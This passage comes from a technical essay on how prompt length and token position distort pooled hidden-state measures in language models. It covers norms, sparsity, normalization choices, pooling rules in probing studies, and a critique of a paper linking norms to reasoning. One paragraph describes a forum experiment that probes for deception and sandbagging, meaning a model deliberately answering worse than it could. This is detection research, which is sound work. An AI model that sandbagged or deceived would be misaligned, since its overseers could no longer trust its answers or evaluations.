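Subtracting the position part makes the average hidden state the same at every position, but hidden states can still vary more at some positions than at others. Suppose the global mean has norm 30, and the expected squared distance of hidden states from it is 864 at position 20 and 1,125 at position 80. A typical norm is then √(900 + 864) = 42 at position 20 and √(900 + 1,125) = 45 at position 80. This gap of 3 remains after the correction because the correction equalizes only the means.

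Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found a difference of this kind in two pretrained models. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states from many texts, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those states vary. The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position, but it stayed almost constant in artificial data designed to have the same statistics at every position.

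Subtracting one vector from all the hidden states at a position doesn't change the distances between them, so it can't change their intrinsic dimension. Lubana and colleagues describe later activations as denser, but they measured a set of hidden states, so their result doesn't show that any single vector has lower Hoyer sparsity.

Dividing every coordinate by its own standard deviation at each position would equalize the coordinates' spread, but it would also destroy the sparsity comparison, because a coordinate that is always large would end up on the same scale as the rest. For norm and sparsity, scoring the original vectors first and then converting the scores to z-scores is safer.

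### Leaving out early tokens and template tokens

A simpler approach is to exclude tokens whose position or role makes them unusual. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) includes an erratum about an earlier version that had kept the BOS token for one family of protein models and the end token for another. Both tend to have much larger norms than other tokens. Excluding them raised the estimates of effective dimension, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. The study's other main result, on sensitivity to context, hardly changed.

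How many tokens to exclude depends on the model and the layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalization layers, the first token's norm is similar to that of other tokens. The first token therefore no longer needs special treatment in that model. In the models studied by Dong, Li and colleagues, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors after the first layer. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across all positions, so an exclusion rule that works in an early layer may leave a lot of positional variation in a later one.

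Excluding more early tokens doesn't correct for a steady drift. When norms rise by 0.05 per position, the gap between the two groups is 1.5 whether the first token or the first ten are excluded, because the midpoints of the remaining positions are 30 apart in both cases. Excluding ten also removes half of group A's tokens.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged the hidden states of short stories from the 50th token on, because the emotion in the story should be apparent by then. Skipping the first 49 tokens also removes the positions where position effects tend to be largest, but it would leave no tokens to average in a 20-token prompt.

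Excluding template tokens (the BOS token, role markers and closing tokens) means averaging only over the user's text. Template tokens then can't have a different weight in the average for short and long prompts. However, the template can still influence the activations of the user's tokens, which can attend to the template tokens before them.

### Scaling each token to unit norm

Dividing each hidden state by its own norm gives them all a norm of 1. This removes real differences in norm along with spurious ones, so it can't be used to study norms. It also doesn't change Hoyer sparsity, Top-k energy or effective rank, so any effect of position on a token's sparsity remains.

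Scaling does help with averaged vectors, because it stops the first token from dominating. In the earlier example with an orthogonal first token and a cosine of 0.5 between later tokens, the norm of the averaged vector fell by 27% between 20 and 80 tokens. With every token scaled to length 1, the norm rises by 2%, from 0.69 to 0.70.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scales each hidden state at the last prompt token to length 1, averages the scaled states for each type of response, and takes the difference between the averages as a direction. Scaling suits this purpose because the method requires a direction, not a magnitude.

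### Standardizing within a single prompt

Another option is to normalize each token with the mean and standard deviation of the tokens in its own prompt. Every prompt's average z-score is then exactly zero, so averages cannot be used to compare groups of prompts.

Length also affects the individual z-scores. In the running example, the first token's z-score would be 4.4 in group A and 8.9 in group B, and every later token's would be −0.23 in group A and −0.11 in group B. The norms are the same in both groups, but the z-scores differ because the outlier makes up a larger share of the tokens in a shorter prompt.

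Within-prompt standardization suits questions about change within one text. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for hidden-state coordinates that respond when a model's chance of solving a math problem suddenly changes. They estimated that chance after each paragraph of the model's response by having the model finish the response several times. They then standardized each coordinate over the response's tokens and averaged it by paragraph.

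Their stated aim was to remove "sample-specific baseline activation levels". This suits their question of which paragraph raised or lowered the chance of success, since a coordinate that is high throughout a response doesn't help answer it. But the method also makes each paragraph's average depend on the others. In a response with two paragraphs of equal length, for example, the two averages must be equal and opposite.

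Xu and colleagues also predicted whether the model would answer a given problem correctly, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They describe no such standardization for this predictor. The comparison here is between prompts, so length can affect it. The predictor had an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

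### Late positions and the choice of reference corpus

It may seem natural to use the study's own prompts as the reference. But if only one group has long prompts, the late positions will have nothing else to compare with. Suppose the groups have equal numbers of prompts, the profile is flat at 42 after the first token, and a real effect raises group B's norms by 2:

| | Positions 2–20 | Positions 21–80 | Average over the prompt |
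|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 43 | 44 | |
| Group A minus reference | −1 | | −1 |
| Group B minus reference | +1 | 0 | +0.24 |

The estimated difference is 1.24 instead of 2. At positions 21 to 80, the researcher has compared group B with itself.

A separate corpus of long texts solves this problem, but it has to cover every position in the study. Dong, Li and colleagues trained variants of a small Llama-type model with a 2,048-token context window and ran them on texts of 8,192 tokens. In most variants the positional vectors changed rapidly beyond the window, so a researcher couldn't have predicted them from the earlier positions.

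The reference corpus should also resemble the prompts, because normalization biases the comparison if norms vary with position differently in the two. Suppose norms rise by 0.05 per position in the corpus but are flat in the prompts. Normalization then lowers group B by 1.5 relative to group A, creating an artifact as large as the one it removed in the first example. If the corpus norms are instead too low by the same amount at every position, both groups shift equally and the comparison is unaffected.

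Song and Zhong's measurements suggest this concern is realistic. In most layers of Llama 2, the relative size of the position part was about 0.22 on code from GitHub, 0.15 on web text and 0.06 on Wikipedia. The position part lay almost entirely along one direction, and its size barely changed from layer to layer. This resembles the plateau of massive activations, so part of the difference between the corpora may come from where the first period or newline occurs.

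*LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of how hidden states relate to correct answers, took its reference values from separate subsets of the same datasets, so the reference text matched the test examples in genre without including them. Its classifiers did about equally well with and without normalization, but the study standardized each coordinate without regard to position, so this result is weak evidence about per-position normalization.

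To check the chosen corpus, a researcher can take neutral texts of the same genre as the prompts, cut them to 20 and 80 tokens, and apply the whole procedure to them. The average z-score should be close to zero at both lengths.

### Distance from the end, and template roles

Normalizing by position from the start doesn't control for distance from the end. The last token of a 20-token prompt is compared with tokens at position 20 of the reference texts, where most of the longer texts are in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the last five tokens of any prompt have norms one standard deviation above normal, perhaps because they contain the question. These five tokens alone would give group A an average z-score of 5/19 = 0.26 and group B one of 5/79 = 0.06, even though the endings behave the same way in both groups.

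A token's position from the start and its distance from the end together determine the prompt's length, so normalizing for both at once allows comparisons only between prompts of equal length. The running example has no prompts of equal length.

Template tokens are also hard to normalize by position. In a single-turn prompt, the marker that opens the user's turn always comes at the same position, so we can't tell whether its role or its position made its activations unusual. The position of the closing tokens varies with prompt length, but a closing token at position 80, for example, is compared mostly with ordinary words, so a high z-score may reflect only its role. It is better to compare it with the same closing token in reference prompts of similar length.

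### Length effects that remain after normalization

Even perfect z-scores leave the maximum dependent on length, because the longer prompt still has more tokens.

The noise in an averaged vector still shrinks as n grows. Subtracting the global mean along with the position part makes the vector's norm fall more, because it removes the shared direction that limited the drop. With independent noise, the norm then falls by half between 20 and 80 tokens, compared with at most 30% in the earlier examples that kept the shared mean.

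For these statistics, the researcher can standardize the prompt's final score instead of its tokens. The researcher computes the same statistic, either the maximum or the norm of the averaged vector, on reference texts cut to the prompt's length, and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to calculate the prompt's z-score. A group A prompt is compared with 20-token texts and a group B prompt with 80-token texts. The reference texts still have to resemble the prompts, including in how strongly their tokens are correlated.

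## Testing a claimed shift when the summaries disagree

Summaries of the same prompts can show opposite shifts, and a researcher then has to work out which one to believe. Adding a real effect to the running example can show how. The model now processes group B differently, so every token after the first has norm 44.1, which is 5% higher than the 42 in group A. The first token still has norm 600 in both groups.

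### The running example with a real effect

| Summary | Group A (20 tokens) | Group B (80 tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm, all tokens | 69.9 | 51.0 | −27% |
| Average norm, first 20 tokens | 69.9 | 71.9 | +3% |
| Average norm without the first token | 42.0 | 44.1 | +5% |
| Last token's norm | 42.0 | 44.1 | +5% |
| Largest norm | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Norm of the averaged vector | 41.7 | 31.9 | −24% |
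| Norm of the averaged vector without the first token | 30.5 | 31.4 | +3% |

The last two rows use the earlier assumptions that later tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and that the first token is orthogonal to them.

A reader who saw only the raw average would conclude that group B has much weaker activations and might try to explain a drop that doesn't exist. The norm of the averaged vector would lead to the same mistake. The largest norm alone would suggest that the model treats the groups identically.

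Cutting the prompts to 20 tokens shows the effect in the right direction but understates its size. The first token accounts for 43% of group A's total norm and is the same in both groups, so it dilutes the difference. Leaving it out recovers the full 5% difference.

The raw average combines the effect of length with the real effect. An ordinary 80-token prompt would average 49.0, so length lowers the average by 20.9 and the real effect raises it by only 2.1.

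However, leaving out the first token gives the right answer only because the position profile is flat after it. The later tokens of group B are, on average, 30 positions further into the prompt than those of group A. If norms rose by 0.07 per position in every text, this difference in position would produce a gap of 2.1 even with no real effect.

Over positions 2 to 20, the two groups' norms average 42.0 and 44.1. Neither the first token nor a drift with position can explain this gap, because the comparison excludes the first token and uses the same positions in both groups. To test the rest of group B, the researcher can compare positions 21 to 80 with the same positions in ordinary texts. Together, the comparisons show that group B's norms are higher throughout the prompt, but they don't identify which feature of its content raises them.

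### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The average differs, but not at matched length | Length artifact, or an effect in the tokens that truncation removed | Compare the removed positions with ordinary texts |
| The difference changes sign without the first token | The first token's weight in the average | Compare positions 2 onward at equal length |
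| Only the last token differs | Different final tokens, planned response length, or an effect at the end of the prompt | Give every prompt the same ending |
| Only the maximum differs | More tokens in one group, or a few unusual tokens | Use equal numbers of tokens and list the tokens that supply the maximum |
| The averaged vector differs, but the average of token scores doesn't | More complete cancellation in longer prompts, or token vectors that point in more similar directions | Average equal numbers of tokens |
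| The average differs after adding an instruction, but not over the original question | The instruction's own tokens | Report the two sets of tokens separately |
| All summaries differ in the same direction | Real shift, or a drift with position | Measure the position profile |

The first pattern is easy to misread, because truncation can remove a real effect that occurs late in the prompts. Selecting complete prompts of equal length avoids this.

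A real difference at the last token can also barely change the average. If only the last token of each group B prompt had norm 50 instead of 42, the average without the first token would rise by 0.1.

Summaries can agree even when there is no real effect, because they can all vary with prompt length. If norms rise steadily with position and there is no real effect, group B still has a higher average without the first token, a higher last-token norm and a higher maximum after the first token. All three then show a shift that comes entirely from position. They also use the same tokens from the same prompts, so they are not independent evidence.

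### Comparisons of pooling rules in probes

Probing studies show how much the pooling rule can change a published result. A probe uses the whole pooled vector instead of its norm or sparsity, but the researcher still must choose how to combine the tokens.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used probes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. Reading the probe at the last token separated the labels better than max pooling in all six combinations of model and concept. They computed the probe directions from last-token states, which may favor that reading.

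In a study of financial texts, max pooling did better. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to detect sentences about environmental, social and governance topics, with 2,000 sentences for each. They tried three pooling rules in four models. These were the most accurate combinations:

| Topic | Best pooling rule | Model | Accuracy |
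|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token | Qwen-3-8B | 95.1% |
| Social | Maximum | Qwen-3-8B | 92.2% |
| Governance | Maximum | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% |

Each winner is the best of 12 combinations, and the 95% confidence intervals for the probes extend about 1 to 1.6 percentage points either way, so a small lead could be chance. Max pooling could also gain accuracy from length if sentences about a topic tend to be longer than the others. A length-only baseline would show how large that advantage could be.

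Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared using the last token's activation with using the mean over all tokens. They used probes to separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information, in one dataset from Twitter and one from Reddit. When the probe direction was the difference between the two class means, both methods gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better and reached about 0.8.

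Mean pooling was less stable on the Reddit texts, which average 58.5 tokens, than on the Twitter texts, which average 38.9. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal in texts with more context. But the Reddit dataset has only 384 training examples, compared with 3,200 for Twitter, and a smaller training set could make the probes less stable regardless of text length.

A 2026 forum experiment found that the pooling rule could reverse the direction of a result. The experimenter trained probes to detect deception in role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives worse answers than it could. The test used 912 responses and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one condition, the experimenter replaced each response with a fixed sentence containing only the selected answer.

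| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence changed the number of tokens in the whole-response average, while the other pooling rule always used four tokens. The fixed sentence also removed the original reasoning, so length is only one possible cause of the difference. Training a separate probe for each pooling rule could also have contributed. A separate problem is that a question's source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946.

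### Averaging generated tokens

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They held the number of tokens constant by keeping the hidden states of 128 generated tokens for each caption. They then used debiased CKA to compare the pooled states with those of an image model, which measured whether captions of similar-looking images had similar pooled states.

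The mean of the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than max pooling or any single token. Every caption had the same number of generated tokens, so differences in token count can't explain the result.

Averaging the prompt tokens gave only 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Length may contribute, because prompt length varies with the caption. The opening instruction has the same hidden states in every prompt, and it gets more weight in an average that includes it when the caption is short. But individual generated tokens also scored higher than individual prompt tokens, so averaging doesn't fully explain the low score.

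Wang and colleagues also tested whether averaging raises the score simply by reducing noise. They added random noise to the averaged states 100 times and compared the scores with those of the original averages. The original averages scored higher when each caption was paired with its own image, but not after the researchers shuffled the images.

This control shows that reducing noise doesn't create a match between unrelated captions and images, but noise reduction could still explain the gain on correct pairs. If every token held the same information plus independent noise, averaging would improve the match for correct pairs without changing it for shuffled ones.

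Another of their results is harder to explain by noise reduction alone. When Qwen processed text that a different model had written, its score first rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. Later tokens must therefore have moved the average away from the image. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the text contradicted information Qwen had learned, as when the other model placed a Dublin power station in Canada.

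The five comparisons differ in how much control they provide over length:

| Comparison | Result | Does length vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Last token better than maximum in six of six cases | Yes, between answers and between reviews |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | Last token best on one topic, maximum on two | Yes, between sentences |
| Yao and colleagues | Last token generally better than mean in deeper layers | Yes, within and between datasets |
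| Deception probe | Change in AUROC reverses with the pooling rule | Yes for the whole response, no for the last four tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Mean better than any single generated token | No for generated tokens, yes for prompts |

These results show that the pooling rule matters, but not how much of its effect comes from length. In the first three studies, both rules process the same texts, so the input lengths are identical. The pooled vectors can still differ between rules in how much information about length they contain.

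### How sensitivity to small changes depends on length

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound, for a simplified one-layer transformer, on the probability that a small change to the input moves the pooled vector by more than a chosen distance. The bound includes a factor that depends on the pooling rule and the number of tokens n. This factor is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for the last token, and √n for the sum. It is also √n for the coordinate-wise maximum, as long as n is no larger than the width of the hidden state.

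| Tokens | Mean | Last token | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The factors are closest for short inputs, where averaging smooths out less of a change. The table doesn't give the full dependence on length, because the rest of the bound, which the summaries share, also contains n. When the attention term dominates, this shared part grows in proportion to n. In that case, going from 20 to 80 tokens halves the mean's factor and quadruples the shared part, so the mean's full bound doubles.

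An upper bound also doesn't show how far real pooled vectors move. The theorem compares two inputs with the same number of tokens, so it doesn't apply to the difference between a 20-token prompt and an 80-token prompt.

### Does a larger norm signal more intense reasoning?

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) claim that the norm of a model's hidden states indicates how intensively it is reasoning. They studied Qwen3 models and Llama models trained on reasoning examples. Each model answered the same questions both with an explicit chain of thought and directly. The runs they compare usually differ in length, because a chain of thought adds text before the answer.

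The paper combines tokens differently in different parts of the argument:

| Evidence | Aggregation | How length could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms over the course of a response | None | Later positions may come from different kinds of response |
| Norms across layers | Average of token norms | Only through the position profile and the mix of tokens |
| Theorem | Norm of the averaged vector | Longer responses usually have a lower value |
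| Choice between candidate responses | Sum over tokens and layers | Longer responses have a higher value |
| Comparison of benchmarks | Sum over tokens | Longer responses have a higher value |

The token-by-token comparison is the best evidence that length isn't the only cause. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm stayed higher with a chain of thought throughout the response. The comparison doesn't sum or average across tokens, so response length can't produce the gap through either calculation. But the two responses contain different words, and the norm may reflect those words rather than the intensity of reasoning.

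The layer averages include only response tokens, so they avoid the large norm at the start of the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva found that typical norms hardly change with position in the answers of most instruction-tuned models, which also makes a large length artifact less likely here.

The theorem assumes that reasoning adds a component to the average hidden state, nearly at a right angle to the component shared by responses with and without a chain of thought. It derives limits on the total activation of reasoning features from the resulting increase in the average's squared norm. In measurements on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, the shared component had norm 186, the reasoning component had norm 117, and their cosine similarity was 0.057. These figures imply that the average has norm 225 with a chain of thought, compared with about 186 without one. Averaging over more tokens cancels more noise,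 which would lower the longer response's norm, so this length effect can't explain the increase.

But these limits are looser than they appear. They put the total activation between about one and √k times the norm of the reasoning component, where k is the number of sparse autoencoder features active at one token. The proof applies the √k limit to activations averaged over a whole response, and longer responses activate more distinct features. If all 668 features that Zhang, Ding and colleagues selected are active somewhere in the response, the upper limit is about 26 times the lower one.

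Length is a more serious problem for the sums. To choose between several responses to a question, the method adds up the norms of every output token over the upper two-thirds of the layers and picks the response with the highest total. At one layer, a 1,000-token response with an average norm of 44.1 scores 44,100, while a 1,100-token response with an average norm of 42 scores 46,200. The second response scores higher because it is 10% longer, even though the first has a 5% higher average norm.

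Another version in the appendix adds up only the norm peaks in the last third of the response and the last quarter of the layers. A longer response has more tokens in its last third, so this score can also grow with length. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that choosing responses by this score gives more accurate ones than choosing by average log-probability, which doesn't grow with length in the same way. Always choosing the longest response would be a more informative baseline.

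The benchmark comparison also uses a total for each response. In Qwen3-8B, the totals were much higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on the broader MMLU-Pro. Zhang, Ding and colleagues interpret this as more intense reasoning, but harder problems usually need longer solutions, which could raise the total without changing any token's norm. They divide every total by 4,096 to make the graph easier to read, but that doesn't correct for length because the divisor is the same for every response.

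They also use the totals to argue that one norm threshold can't identify important tokens on every benchmark. That may be true, but the totals aren't good evidence for it, because a threshold applies to one token at a time.

The paper's correlations don't show that a response with more reasoning has a higher norm. The norm had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with reasoning-feature activation, but the data points were a model's layers, not its responses. Two quantities that both rise from layer to layer will correlate even if neither affects the other. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* describes such a rise in the norm for GPT2-XL, a much older model.

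In a causal test, Zhang, Ding and colleagues reduced high-norm hidden states in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their size. In Qwen3-14B, doing this to 1% of tokens lowered AIME accuracy from 66.3% to 30.1%, while doing it to randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy to 43.3%. Both conditions affect the same share of tokens, so length can't easily explain the difference.

The result shows that the model depends on high-norm states, but not that those states contain reasoning. Zeroing a few massive activations also ruins performance, although their values barely change with the text. Shrinking a large vector to a tenth of its size removes more than shrinking a small one by the same factor, so a better control would remove the same amount from both.

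Zhang, Ding and colleagues give a more qualified account in their slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They associate the norms at each layer and the size of the late rise with the task's subject, and difficulty with a separate measure, the "amplification ratio". Furuya and Tanimura (2026) warn in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* that coarse aggregation may hide how reasoning differs between tokens and layers.

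The paper provides reasonable evidence that token norms differ between responses with and without a chain of thought, but the sums don't show that reasoning is more intense on harder benchmarks. Comparing average norms over equal numbers of response tokens, along with the response lengths, would test that claim more directly.

### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to reconstruct a prompt-level statistic and judge how length could affect it. For the running example, a report could include this information:

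| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and layer | Euclidean norm of the hidden state at one named middle layer |
| Tokens included | All prompt tokens, with a second result that leaves out the first |
| Order of operations | Compute each token's norm, then average the norms |
| Length distributions | 20 tokens in every group A prompt and 80 in every group B prompt |
| Position profile | In ordinary texts, 600 at the first position and 42 at positions 2 to 80 |
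| Average with the first token | 69.9 in group A and 51.0 in group B |
| Average without the first token | 42.0 in group A and 44.1 in group B |
| Average at positions 2 to 20 | 42.0 in group A and 44.1 in group B |

With real prompts, the list of included tokens should also cover the chat format, any added instruction and any generated text. The full distribution of lengths should be reported as well as the average. The position profile should show the spread at each position and identify the texts used to calculate it.

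Researchers should also report which result they chose as the main one before seeing the data. Three pooling rules, each with and without the first token, give 168 results in a model with 28 layers. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about eight will look significant even when the groups don't differ.
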